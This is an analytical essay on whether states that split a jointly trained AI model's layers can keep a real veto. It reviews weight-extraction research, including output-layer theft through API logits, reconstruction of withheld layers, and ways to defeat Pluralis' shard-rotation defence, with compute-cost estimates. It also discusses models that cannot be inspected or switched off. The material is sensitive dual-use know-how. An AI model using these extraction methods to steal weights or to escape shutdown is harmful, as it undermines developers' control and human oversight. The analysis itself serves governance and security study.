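Recovering the missing weights is different from recovering what the model can do. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* makes this precise with definitions borrowed from cryptography. In its weight-recovery game, a developer trains weights W and releases a protected version. An attacker studies that version and guesses W*. The scheme is secure if, for every efficient attacker,

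Pr[distance(W*, W) ≤ δ] ≤ ε

where δ is the largest error that still counts as success and ε is negligibly small.

The paper treats this as a weak form of security, because attackers can often get what they want without the original weights. A scheme that fails even this test is therefore plainly insecure. TaylorMLP, which replaces some of a language model's weights with other numbers that let the model run, but only slowly, failed the test. The attack recovered 99.76% to 100% of the protected weights, each to within 1%, for $0.01 to $0.22 per model.

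Under a stricter definition, the attacker receives two models trained on the same data, along with the protected version of one of them, and must identify which model was protected. A scheme is secure if the attacker can do no better than guess. Shamir's secret sharing meets this definition, but dividing a model by layers does not, because a coalition can compare the layers it holds with those of the two models.

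A veto requires a lower bound on the resources needed to complete the model, which neither definition provides. No one appears to have proved such a bound for any large network.

### When a joint model has a public relative

Whether these results apply to a jointly owned model depends mainly on how the partners made it. They might fine-tune an open model to save most of the cost of training, as Mistral did with Llama 2 for the model that later leaked as Miqu. Any coalition could then download the open model's version of the absent state's layers, and the veto would cover only the changes that joint training made to them. Longer joint training would presumably strengthen the veto, but none of these studies measured how quickly.

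A model trained from scratch has no such relative. Two networks trained from different random weights usually represent information differently, so a layer from one cannot simply replace a layer in the other, even if they have the same design. The coalition would have to fill the gap with random numbers or copies of neighbouring layers, as in the experiments on missing layers.

The partners could still create a relative by accident. If they published an early version of their model and continued training the same weights, the published version would provide substitutes for every shard. Redrawing the boundaries between shards carries a similar risk. Suppose state A holds layers 1 to 40 in one version of the model, and the partners move layers 31 to 40 to state B before training the next version from the same weights. If A secretly keeps its old copies, it has close substitutes for ten of B's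 layers.

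## What outputs and activations reveal about a withheld layer

If a joint model has no public relative, a coalition can't download a substitute for a missing shard, but its members will have learned something about the absent state's layers each time they ran the model together, perhaps for years. When the missing part is one layer that only multiplies and adds, a few thousand observations can be enough to calculate its weights. No one has done this for a block of complete transformer layers, so a coalition missing such a block would have to train a replacement on its records of those runs.

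### A final layer whose inputs are known

Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues (2021), in *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models*, studied text classifiers that consist of a public language model, BERT, and one private layer on top. BERT turns a sentence into a list y of n numbers, and the private layer turns that list into a score for each category:

z = A y + b

Here A and b hold the private weights. An attacker can compute y by running BERT on a sentence, and can get the answer by sending that sentence to the company's service. Each sentence gives one linear equation in n + 1 unknown weights for each category, so n + 1 suitable sentences are enough to solve for all the weights.

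Services usually return probabilities instead of scores, but the difference between the logarithms of two probabilities equals the difference between the corresponding scores. The attacker can therefore recover the layer except for one unknown quantity added equally to every category's weights, which has no effect on the probabilities.

BERT-base produces lists of 768 numbers. Queries with 769 sentences were enough to copy a classifier that judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, and the copy agreed with the original on every test sentence. Copying a classifier for a harder task, judging how two sentences relate, took about 1,500 queries, twice the length of the list.

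Those classifiers were weak, scoring 75% and 43%, because the team had left BERT's own layers unchanged. Fine-tuning all the layers raised the scores to 91% and 83%, but the public BERT then no longer produced the right inputs for the private layer. The copies agreed with the originals only 83% and 44% of the time.

Former partners in a joint project would have the exact inputs to the withheld layer, even for a strong model, because their own layers computed them. If a state held only the output layer and shared its full probabilities, the others could probably calculate that layer's weights from their records.

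### Recovering a layer from its outputs alone

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered an output layer without knowing its inputs. A language model's output layer multiplies the last list of activations by a table W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. If that list contains 4,096 numbers (the model's width) and the vocabulary contains 100,000 tokens, the model produces 100,000 scores that can vary in only 4,096 independent ways.

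Suppose a model has width 2 and knows four words. Three prompts produce the activations (3, 1), (1, 2) and (5, 0).

| Word | Row of W | Score, prompt 1 | Score, prompt 2 | Score, prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1, 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| dog | 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| fish | 1, 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| bird | 2, −1 | 5 | 0 | 10 |

An observer sees only the scores. The scores for prompt 3 are twice those for prompt 1 minus those for prompt 2, and the scores for every further prompt will also be a linear combination of those for prompts 1 and 2. The observer can conclude that the model's width is 2.

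In real models, rounding errors blur this pattern, so the researchers measured how much each independent direction contributes to the scores and looked for a sudden drop. This gave the width to within one on five of six open models. The exception was GPT-2 Small, whose width of 768 appeared to be 757 because the model barely uses the other 11 directions.

The first two score columns also nearly give the layer itself. Written as a table, they equal W multiplied by a 2 × 2 matrix G:

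W G, where G = [3 1; 1 2]

The columns of G are the activations for the first two prompts. For example, multiplying the row for "bird", (2, −1), by G gives its scores on those prompts, (5, 0).

An outside customer can recover the output layer only up to multiplication by an unknown square matrix G, which is as wide as the model. Carlini and colleagues proved that outputs alone cannot fully remove this uncertainty, because the outputs would be identical if the earlier layers transformed the activations and the output layer reversed the transformation. They could in principle reduce the uncertainty to a rotation, but had no efficient way to do so. If a provider stores each weight in 4 or 8 bits, very few choices of G would give properly rounded weights, though finding the right one may be impractically hard.

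A coalition that holds all the layers before the output layer avoids this problem. It computed the activations, so it knows G and can reverse the multiplication, which turns (5, 0) back into (2, −1).

### The price of OpenAI's output layers

OpenAI's service returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but customers could raise the scores of chosen tokens. The researchers raised the scores of a few tokens at a time until they had covered the whole vocabulary. OpenAI gave them permission beforehand and confirmed the widths they found.

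| Model | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the output layer |
|---|---|---|
| ada | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The team extracted two layers, those of ada and babbage, for less than $20 in total. The recovered weights were typically off by 0.0005 to 0.0007, compared with about 0.02 for a random layer in the team's tests on open models. The abstract's figure of under $2,000 for GPT-3.5 fits only the cheaper of the two versions in the table. The team did not extract either version's layer, to protect the weights.

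At OpenAI's request, the team also withheld GPT-3.5's width. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently found the same weakness and estimated the width at about 4,096. They measured between 4,600 and 4,650 but chose the lower figure because they reasoned that faulty outputs would inflate the measurement and that widths are usually powers of two.

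Both OpenAI and Google changed their services before the attack became public, to block it or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested, among other measures, stopping customers from adjusting scores and reading probabilities in the same query, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive. Finlayson and colleagues thought OpenAI was relying on the remaining methods being expensive. For a model like GPT-3.5, they estimated that collecting enough outputs would cost $410 with probabilities and $16,384 without them. Removing score adjustment would stop the attack, since no one knew another way to obtain the full outputs. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models still give customers scores for the twenty most likely tokens.

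In a joint project, the state that runs the output layer could give its partners only the chosen token and withhold the probabilities. But this would protect little of the model. Llama2-70B's output layer has about 262 million of the model's 70 billion weights, or 0.4%, and the earlier results on hidden final layers suggest that a coalition could retrain it anyway.

Sharing some full outputs could also help the partners detect whether the state that runs the output layer had replaced or retrained it without telling the others. Finlayson and colleagues found that the set of outputs a model can produce works as a signature. In their test, an output from one saved version of a small model, Pythia-70m, fitted that version but not the ones saved just before and after it.

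### Why the calculation stops at one layer

The calculation works because the output layer is linear, so doubling its input doubles its output. Earlier layers also contain nonlinear steps, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack past them.

Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, have since recovered the weights of a feed-forward step, which is not linear, but only in isolation. Many current language models use the design they studied:

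y = W_o (σ(W_g x) ⊙ (W_u x))

The layer multiplies the input x by two weight matrices, W_g and W_u, and applies the nonlinear function σ to the first result. It then multiplies the two results elementwise (⊙) and applies a third matrix, W_o, to produce the output. The researchers chose inputs freely and observed the outputs. By comparing the outputs for x and −x, they could separate parts of the calculation that are mixed together in a single output.

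In six feed-forward steps from a Qwen model, the recovered version's typical error was below 0.001% when the target computed at high precision. When the target used lower precision, as real models do, typical errors in four experiments ranged from 0.3% to 4.6%, and no recovered step matched every stored weight. The Qwen tests covered only 128 of the 1,024 output numbers.

States A and C, on either side of a block held by B, would have part of the access that this method needs. State A chooses the activations that go into B's block, and C receives what comes out. But B's block would contain thirty feed-forward steps alternating with thirty attention steps, and the method does not cover attention. A and C would also never see the activations inside the block, which is a reason to give each state consecutive layers. If the states held alternate layers, each layer's inputs and outputs would pass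 through other states' computers, and its owner could hide only the weights.

### What the neighbours of a block can record

A and C may be unable to calculate B's weights, but they could still use their records of joint runs to train new layers that imitate B's. With 10,000 numbers in each list, as before, every token adds a 40-kilobyte example. A hundred billion examples would fill 4 petabytes, or a couple of hundred large hard drives, so a state could store them.

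A lack of information would not prevent the recovery of the withheld layer B. If B holds 100 billion weights, ten million tokens give as many output numbers as unknown weights. A service with a million users could produce that many tokens in less than an hour. Having as many equations as unknowns does not guarantee that nonlinear equations can be solved, but it suggests that the main obstacle is finding the right weights by training.

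Neither A nor C could build these records alone, since A lacks the outputs and C lacks the inputs. They would have to plan ahead, or at least each keep its half and label it so that the halves can be matched later. B could look for strange inputs like those Shi and Fu used, but it could not distinguish recording from normal use. Experiments on text classifiers suggest that an attacker does not need strange inputs. A copy of one fine-tuned classifier made using ordinary sentences agreed with the original on 81% of test sentences, compared with 63% for a copy made using random strings.

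The records for the other two shards would be less complete. If C left, A and B would have every input to C's layers, but the only outputs they would have are the tokens or probabilities C had shared. If A left, B and C would have A's output activations, but would know the corresponding text only for questions they had submitted themselves or obtained some other way.

Joint training would reveal more, because the gradients that B receives from C and sends to A together show how B's layers respond to small changes in their input. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier work that copied a two-layer network almost exactly from gradients alone. But the weights change throughout training, so each gradient describes a slightly different version of B's layers.

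### How well replacement blocks learn

The closest tests of a replacement block come from research on making models smaller. Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *ReplaceMe*, removed a run of layers from a language model and put one linear step in its place. They fitted this step to the activations before and after the gap, which is the same kind of record that A and C would have:

L ≈ Y + M T

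L is the list that the last removed layer outputs. M is the output of the feed-forward step just before the gap, and Y is the list to which the model adds M. The team chose the table T to make the two sides as similar as possible on 8,000 samples of text, without training the model further.

Removing a quarter of the layers of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 lowered its average accuracy on six tests from 70% to 63% when a linear step replaced them, and to 58% when the model skipped them. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, perplexity rose from 3.1 to 15.9 with the linear step and to 2,217 without it. The step adds no weights because it can be merged into an existing layer.

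The accuracy figures make the repair look better than it was, because all six tests offer between two and four answers and guessing would score about 37%. The repaired model kept roughly four fifths of the original's accuracy above that level. With half the layers gone, average accuracy was 38.6%, about the same as guessing. Fitting on ordinary web pages instead of questions and answers lowered accuracy to 58%, so a coalition's replacement might also be good only at the kinds of work in its records.

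A nonlinear replacement could learn more. LLM-Streamline fills the gap with a small network, which it trains first to imitate the original layers' output activations and then on text. With a quarter of the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 removed, this method kept 92.0% of the original model's average score over ten tests, according to results that Shopkhoev and colleagues collected. The linear step kept 92.5%, and skipping the layers and then fine-tuning kept 90.3%. These differences are too small to show that imitation gives a large advantage. On a Chinese test of choosing the right idiom, the original model scored 41.6%, the small network 24.1% and the linear step 25.2%.

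As in the earlier pruning studies, those teams picked the layers whose removal does the least harm. But they used tiny substitutes, whereas a coalition could use a full-size block and far more data. When Huang and colleagues trained substitutes on recorded outputs, the attack failed for the first layers of Llama 2, but it used only 51,000 examples. No one appears to have published a test with a third of a language model missing and billions of recorded examples, so the result of such a test can only be inferred.

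A rough calculation shows why states should want that test. Suppose a replacement for B's thirty layers needed 100 billion recorded tokens, about as many as NVIDIA used to repair its pruned models, and the original model had trained on 10 trillion. The coalition would process 1% as many tokens and train only a third of the layers, so it would need about 0.3% of the original compute, which fits within a secret budget of 1%. The weakest assumption is the 100 billion tokens, which may be too few because NVIDIA's repairs started from trained layers, while B's replacement would start from random numbers or copies of neighbouring layers. Even a close imitation of B's layers might leave the model worse at reasoning over thousands of tokens, as removing layers did.

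B could limit how many tokens the project processes, which would make its partners' records less useful but also restrict what the model can be used for. Another option is to keep changing the format of the activations that pass between states, as *Unextractable Protocol Models* does, so that records from different days no longer match unless the coalition can align them by running the same inputs again.

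## Shards that change over time so that copies do not fit together

Pluralis, a company that trains models across networks of many participants, proposed changing the format of the activations mainly to defend against theft. *Unextractable Protocol Models* describes its method, which rewrites every shard at short intervals, such as every 30 seconds. The complete model gives the same answers as before, but shards copied at different times do not fit together. Retraining a small language model assembled from mismatched shards took at least 60% of the computing needed to train one from scratch.

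Changing the shards over time makes it harder to collect a model's shards one by one. It protects much less against a coalition of custodians, who hold shards from the same moment and need only a substitute for the missing one.

### Collecting a model piece by piece

Participants in Pluralis' networks lend their computers to train a model and own part of it in return. The company's founder warned in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) that anyone with all the weights could undercut the participants by running the model more cheaply in a single data centre.

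The network that Pluralis describes splits a model into S shards and runs R copies of each, so that it can continue when some participants leave. It assigns computers to shards at random. An attacker can leave and rejoin under new identities until it has held every shard at some point. If it controls a fraction p of the computers and the network draws the assignments T times, the probability that it has collected the whole model is

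[1 − (1 − p)^(RT)]^S

Suppose there are 30 shards with 10 copies of each, and the attacker controls one computer in a thousand. After 1,000 draws, the attacker has a 99.9% chance of having the complete model.

A state that holds the same shard for years can't collect the others this way. It would have to steal them, perhaps B's shard in March and C's in June.

### How two shards change together

Let V be the weights with which A's shard finishes its computation, and U the weights with which B's shard begins. For an input x, A sends B the activations xV, and B multiplies them by U. To change the shards, the two custodians choose a random matrix T that has an inverse, T⁻¹, which undoes its effect. A replaces V with VT, B replaces U with T⁻¹U, and both delete T and their old weights. The joint result stays the same because T and T⁻¹ cancel:

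x (V T) (T⁻¹ U) = x V U

Suppose x = (1, 1), A holds V = [1 2; 3 1], and B holds U = [2 0; 1 1], where semicolons separate the rows. A sends (4, 3), and B turns this into (11, 3). Now let T = [0.6 0.8; −0.8 0.6], whose inverse is [0.6 −0.8; 0.8 0.6]. A's new weights are VT = [−1 2; 1 3], and B's are T⁻¹U = [0.4 −0.8; 2.2 0.6]. A now sends (0, 5) instead of (4, 3), but B's result is still (11, 3). The table shows the results of combining old and new weights.

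| | B's old weights | B's new weights |
|---|---|---|
| A's old weights | (11, 3) | (8.2, −1.4) |
| A's new weights | (5, 5) | (11, 3) |

Someone with A's old shard and B's new one could correct the mismatch by inserting T between them. If the shards have changed many times in between, the missing correction is the product of all the matrices used in those changes, called the bridge matrix.

With residual connections, each layer must convert the incoming list to the new format before adding its correction. The extra matrix it stores for this conversion depends on the formats on both sides of the layer. A thief therefore cannot combine the front of a shard copied at one time with the back copied at another.

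The researchers conclude that a thief would need to obtain every shard within three consecutive periods. The thief has that long because a participant also learns the matrix that links one period to the next. With the numbers used above, the probability of success after 1,000 periods would be about 10⁻⁴³.

That estimate looks too optimistic for a finished model. Two copies of the same shard from different periods contain the same underlying weights, so comparing them reveals how the format changed at both of the shard's boundaries. A thief would only need to copy each pair of neighbouring shards at roughly the same time, a much weaker condition. The researchers give a formula for this condition but apply it only to networks without residual connections. The table compares the three cases.

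| What the thief needs | Chance after 1,000 periods | Chance after 10,000 periods |
|---|---|---|
| Each shard once, with shards that never change | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| Each neighbouring pair within three periods | 1 in 6.5 million | 99.5% |
| All shards within three periods | about 10⁻⁴³ | about 10⁻⁴² |

With a change every 30 seconds, 10,000 periods last three and a half days. The formulas assume that the network reassigns computers every period, but Pluralis recommends leaving each computer with the same shard. It also recommends making newcomers wait two periods and giving priority to those who have waited longest. If the middle row is right, the defence depends heavily on these rules.

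### Accuracy and running costs

Pluralis mostly uses orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. The T in the example is one of them. Their inverses are easy to compute, and choosing them uniformly at random gives a thief no reason to prefer one guess over another. Rounding errors grow only in proportion to the number of changes, whereas with other matrices they can grow exponentially.

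To check the effect of rounding, the researchers changed two small open models, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, 10,000 times in a row. With 32-bit weights, perplexity moved by less than 0.01. With 16-bit weights, rounding errors built up until the models were unusable. Perplexity stayed stable when the researchers instead kept a high-precision copy on disk, applied each change to that copy, and loaded a rounded version into the GPU.

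At one change every 30 seconds, those 10,000 changes cover only three and a half days, but the paper's error analysis suggests that the method would work for much longer. With typical values, the estimated relative error in the high-precision copy is about one part in a million after 10,000 changes. After a year, it would be about one part in ten thousand.

For Llama-3.2-1B, changing the shards every 30 seconds added about 3% to the running time, 0.1% to the data traffic and 10% to the graphics memory. The researchers also report that one change takes about 0.05 seconds, less than 0.2% of 30 seconds. This agrees with the 3% increase in running time if the 0.05 seconds covers only one of the model's 16 layers.

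These measurements come from simulations on one machine, so they leave out delays between distant sites. Network traffic is unlikely to be a serious obstacle for states. If each activation list has 10,000 numbers, a matrix has 100 million, which take up 200 megabytes at two bytes each, as much as the activations for 10,000 tokens.

Training with changing shards also worked in small tests. The researchers trained three sizes of GPT-2, an older language model, on 1.9 billion tokens each and changed the shards every 500,000 tokens. With orthogonal matrices, the final prediction errors were within 0.01 of those from ordinary training. Matrices that also stretched the activations, which they had hoped would make a stolen model harder to retrain, usually made training worse. With moderate stretching, the largest model's error rose from 3.16 to 4.48.

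Changing the shards restricts the choice of optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight updates. The widely used Adam optimiser stores averages of squared gradients, and squaring removes the signs needed to convert the averages to a new format. Pluralis used another optimiser, Muon, which avoids this problem. In its setup, changing the shards every 100 training steps added 1.6% to training time and less than 1% to memory use.

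### The excludability ratio

Economists call a good excludable if its seller can keep people who do not pay from using it. Pluralis measures how excludable a model is by comparing the cost of copying it with the cost of training it:

excludability ratio = C(M′) / C(M)

M is the model the network trained, M′ is the attacker's copy, and C is the compute each one took. The copy counts only if its performance is within a set tolerance of the original's.

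This is nearly the same as completion cost, except that C(M′) includes the compute the attacker spent on taking part. Any measured ratio is likewise only an upper limit.

The researchers think a ratio above 0.1 is very likely out of reach for individual attackers and their coalitions. That may be true of volunteers who contribute a few computers, but a government that could pay for a third of the original training could probably pay for another tenth.

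Long's 2024 paper set a stricter standard, under which no group could extract a usable model with less compute than training from scratch would take. This requires a ratio of at least 1, but his team later measured 0.6.

### Retraining a stitched model

To test recovery, the researchers treated each layer of Llama-3.2-1B as a separate shard and combined the layers as if a thief had copied each at a different time. The thief had every layer, but no two neighbouring layers fit together. The combined model's perplexity was above 60,000, about as bad as that of a model with random weights. The researchers then fine-tuned it on FineWeb, a large public collection of web text. They repeated the test with a model of the same design that they had trained on FineWeb themselves.

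Reaching a perplexity of 20, close to the roughly 19 of Meta's intact model, took at least 60% of the compute that a model with random weights needed. Reaching 17 took about 80%. Matrices that stretched the activations increased the compute needed a little more, but they interfered with training.

A ratio of 0.6 is higher than the figures from DeepMind's 2018 test of retraining a missing layer, but the damage was also far more widespread, because the researchers scrambled all 15 boundaries between the layers of Llama-3.2-1B. Shards split among three states would have only two boundaries. The researchers mention that the best learning rate was close to the fine-tuning rate with few mismatched boundaries and close to the rate for training from scratch with many, but they published results only for many. Repairing two boundaries would probably take a much lower ratio than 0.6, though nobody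 has reported the figure.

The attack was also crude. The thief in this test lacked 15 bridge matrices, one per boundary, each with 2,048 rows and columns. Together they contain about 63 million numbers, or 5% of the model's weights. The team does not report trying to train only these matrices while keeping the layers fixed. Such training would have far less to learn, though it might get stuck with 15 unknown matrices in a row.

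Perplexity on FineWeb is a doubtful measure of what the thief recovered. The model that started from random weights reached a perplexity of 17 after about 20 billion tokens, better than Meta's original, which had trained on 9 trillion. A model trained on 0.2% as much text is very unlikely to match Llama at mathematics or programming, so FineWeb perplexity does not reflect much of what the longer training achieved. The trained layers may be worth more than the test could show. In the experiment by McLeish and colleagues, rearranged layers from the same Llama model kept their advantage over random weights for far more than 20 billion tokens.

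### Partners whose shards already match

Unlike the thief in this test, states in a joint project hold shards that fit together at any given moment, because otherwise the model would not run. A coalition therefore lacks only the absent state's layers, and changing the shards does not make those layers harder to replace. The 60% does not measure how hard it would be to do without one state's shard.

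Neighbours also know how the format changed. A can save each matrix instead of deleting it, or work it out later by comparing its own weights before and after a change. If A and C both have their matrices, they can convert their records of B's inputs and outputs into a single format and train a substitute on them. Changing the format spoils such records only for someone who did not take part in the changes.

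The method also wouldn't help if A and C together stole B's shard once, because they could keep copies of their own shards from the same day. It would help if A alone stole B's shard in March and C's in June. A takes no part in the changes at the boundary between B and C, so it would not have the matrix that connects the two stolen shards.

### Realigning shards with repeated inputs

The researchers point out a direct way to find a missing bridge matrix. If the same text passes through the model at two different times, the activations at a boundary differ only in their format:

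X_new = X_old B

Here X_old and X_new are tables with one row of activations per token, and B is the bridge matrix. If X_old contains enough independent rows, this equation has exactly one solution.

In the 2 × 2 example, two inputs are enough to find T. The input (1, 1) gives (4, 3) before the change and (0, 5) after it, and the input (0, 1) gives (3, 1) before and (1, 3) after. T must be [0.6 0.8; −0.8 0.6], the only matrix that turns both old lists into the new ones. For Llama-3.2-1B, 2,048 suitable tokens, a few pages of text, would be enough. The researchers acknowledge that this would reduce the excludability ratio to nearly zero.

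The researchers reply that an attacker is very unlikely to see the same input twice, because the network sends each request to randomly chosen copies of the shards. During training, the weights would also change between the two sightings, so the activations would not match exactly. An attacker who controlled an earlier shard could force a match by sending the same invented activations both times. The researchers expect the network to detect this, because invented activations would be distributed differently from those of other copies or earlier periods.

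This reply is weaker for a finished model than for one still in training. Many chat services put the same page of instructions at the start of every conversation. Later text does not affect the activations of earlier tokens, so the activations for the instructions would be the same each time except for their format.

A project of three states would have even less protection. It would probably run a single copy of each shard, so every request would follow the same route. State A, which holds the first layers, could submit the same harmless document twice without raising suspicion, but it may not have to. If A had kept its own March shard and stolen B's from the same day, it could run any later document through both to obtain the old activations. It would still need some of the activations that C received in June.

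### Research on realignment outside Pluralis

*Unextractable Protocol Models* was peer reviewed and appeared in the main track of NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, but no one outside Pluralis appears to have published a test of the method. Pluralis has a commercial interest in the result, since its plan to reward contributors depends on models that nobody can extract. Pluralis' *A Third Path* argues that open models today depend on wealthy companies releasing their weights for free.

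Work on joining different networks suggests that realignment may be easier than the recovery test implies. In *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment*, Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2023) combined the main part of one trained network with a classifier built for another. They calculated a linear map between the two, using about as many matched inputs as there are values in the activation list. On an image classification test with 100 categories, the original networks averaged 76% accuracy. The joined networks scored 7% without a map and 71% with an orthogonal map.

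Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, similarly joined language models of different sizes. They ran the first six layers of GPT-2 Small, applied a trained linear map with a constant added, and continued with the later layers of GPT-2 Medium. The combined model had a prediction error of 3.08, compared with 3.07 for the small model and 2.77 for the medium one. When they combined two of Google's Gemma 2 models, the error was 39% higher than the larger model's.

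In Pluralis' scheme, a linear map can always repair the mismatch perfectly, because the mismatch is itself just a matrix. No linear map can perfectly join separately trained models, so the repair should be easier than in these experiments, provided that the attacker has matched activations.

Matched activations may not be necessary. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) translated one model's text embeddings, lists of numbers that each summarise a passage, into another's without using any passages that both models had processed. For two pairs of models, the translation was closest to the correct embedding in 95% and 99% of cases. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) matched or exceeded these results with a linear map, using 60,000 examples instead of 2 million and an ordinary computer processor.

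Both methods rely on the fact that different models tend to place similar texts at similar distances from one another. Multiplying activations by an orthogonal matrix preserves all their distances and angles, so activations recorded from the same model a month apart should resemble each other in this respect more than embeddings from two different models do. Activations inside a language model could still be harder to match, because they describe single tokens rather than whole passages. Testing this on a small open model would take little compute, and the result would matter to states planning to rely on changing shards.

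### Inspecting and stopping the model

The researchers concede that their method makes a model harder to inspect or disable. Nobody ever holds the complete weights, so outsiders cannot examine them for dangerous behaviour. People could use such a network to offer harmful services without fear of a takedown or forensic investigation. The researchers suggest that a varied group of participants monitor the model's behaviour together and publish continuous measurements. They also assume that most participants are honest, which may not hold in a project with only three members.

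Long calls the difficulty of stopping such a model the "No-Off Problem" and considers it the main risk of his approach. A network with many copies of each shard keeps running as long as enough computers stay connected, and participants who earn money from the model have a reason to stay. He suggests that outsiders could wreck a dangerous training run by joining it and submitting false gradients, but better checks on participants' work would prevent this.

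The problem comes from the spare copies, not the changing formats. If each of three states holds the only working copy of its shard, any of them can stop the model by disconnecting. Inspection would still be awkward, because shards that an examiner collected over several days would not fit together. The states could suspend the changes during an inspection, but then anyone who copied the shards during that time would get pieces that fit together.

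## What the experiments mean for custody among states

In the published experiments, restoring a damaged model took from far less than 1% to more than 90% of the original training. None of them covers the case that matters most to a joint project, in which all the custodians but one try to replace a large part of a frontier language model. But they help estimate what a state's veto could be worth. At most, a veto would force the other custodians to repeat the whole training run. For the largest run with a public estimate, that would cost about $490 million and take a little over three months on 100,000 chips. If restoring the model took 35% of the original training, it would cost about $170 million and take five weeks.

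### The results side by side

| Study | What was missing | What the attacker had | Measure of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martic and colleagues | One layer of an image classifier | The other layers and all the training data | Original accuracy | 34% to 44% of the original training steps |
| Xu and colleagues | 16 of 32 layers, chosen to do least harm | The other 16 and the training data | Matching a 16-layer model trained from scratch | Roughly 30% of the tokens |
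| *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* | About half the weights, chosen to do least harm | The intact model as a teacher | Matching a model of the same reduced size | About 2.5% of the tokens |
| *No Free Swap* | One of 36 layers | The other 35 and some short passages | Predicting text | Almost complete after 25,600 tokens |
| Huang and colleagues | The first 2 of 80 layers | The other 78 and 51,000 questions with answers | Sixteen tests | Failed with 0.004% of the original training |
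| Huang and colleagues | The last 2 of 80 layers | The same | The same | About 75% recovered with 0.004% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Parts sealed in secure hardware | The exposed parts, a public relative and a few labels | Accuracy on the private task | 73% to 79%, against 84% with nothing sealed |
| Shopkhoev and colleagues | A quarter of the layers, chosen to do least harm | Activations on both sides of the gap | Six multiple-choice tests | 63%, against 70%, without retraining |
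| Carlini and colleagues | The output layer | The company's public service | The weights, up to an unknown matrix | Under $20 for two small models |
| *Unextractable Protocol Models* | Nothing, but no two neighbouring layers fitted | Every layer and public text | Perplexity of 20 on web text | At least 60% of training from random weights |

These results cannot be meaningfully averaged, because the studies counted different things (training steps, tokens, labels or dollars) and compared them with different baselines. The choice of baseline alone can change a figure several hundredfold. In *Unextractable Protocol Models*, the stitched Llama model needed about 80% as much training as a randomly initialized model to reach a perplexity of 17, but less than 0.2% as much as Meta had given the original.

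The 34% to 44% in the first row is an upper bound, while the 0.004% for the first two layers of Llama2-70B is a lower bound for one method. A true figure of 1% for completing a large model would be consistent with both.

The attackers also had different advantages from those former partners would have. Some teams had an intact teacher or chose which parts to remove, but none had all the training data, years of records, and large data centres.

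The calculations below cover three scenarios, with completion costs of 5%, 35% and 60%. The lowest is twice the figure for NVIDIA's repair and might apply to a coalition with excellent records. The middle one is close to the results for image classifiers and for Xu's half-size language model. The highest comes from the stitched Llama and represents a repair that goes badly.

In 2018, Martic and colleagues also trained versions of AlexNet with about 7 million and 55 million weights and found no significant difference in completion cost. This is a mildly encouraging sign that such percentages carry over to larger models, but the scheduled cut in the learning rate could have hidden a difference here as well, and frontier models are thousands of times larger.

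### Five states with a fifth of the layers each

Suppose states A, B, C, D and E train a 100-layer model together. A holds layers 1 to 20, B holds 21 to 40, and so on. E then refuses a particular use of the model, and the other four decide to go ahead without E. They have 80 layers, the training data and the code.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, estimates that xAI used 246 million H100-hours to train its model Grok 4 (an H100-hour is one hour on one NVIDIA H100 chip). It estimates the cost at $490 million, based on rental prices of about $2 an hour. The training run used roughly 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the most of any run on Epoch AI's list of key findings in September 2026. The estimate is uncertain because it relies on xAI's public statements, which are often vague.

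For a completion cost m and a cluster of N chips, the repair takes

days = m × 246,000,000 / (24 × N)

| Completion cost | Total cost | Cost per coalition state | Time on 100,000 H100s | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $25 million | $6 million | 5 days | 51 days |
| 35% | $172 million | $43 million | 36 days | 1 year |
| 60% | $294 million | $74 million | 62 days | 1.7 years |
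| 100% (from scratch) | $490 million | $123 million | 103 days | 2.8 years |

Even the most expensive repair costs a coalition member less than the $98 million that each of the five states would have paid for the original run.

A cluster of 100,000 chips is large but no longer exceptional. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 graphics processors at one site in Texas. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the smallest of five leading developers already used the equivalent of about 615,000 H100s across all purposes at the end of 2025. Several mid-sized states might need months to gather 100,000 chips, but a coalition that included the United States would not.

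The repair would cost even less if the partners trained their model with less compute than xAI used for Grok 4. Anthropic says that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report by IT之家. backslashN (2026) points out in a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*, that this figure includes reinforcement learning, though a reply notes that the largest Claude models may have used more. If the partners' model took a fifth of Grok 4's compute to train, and the chips were equally efficient, a 35% repair would cost about $34 million and take a week on 100,000 H100s.

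Secrecy would be the coalition's main difficulty. Under Epoch AI's assumptions about chips, cooling and other equipment, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts on average during training, which inspectors or satellites would be very unlikely to miss, while 10,000 draw about 13 megawatts. If the coalition could hide no more than 1% of the original training compute, it would have 2.5 million H100-hours, or about ten days on 10,000 chips. All three scenarios need more than that, and the lowest needs five times as much.

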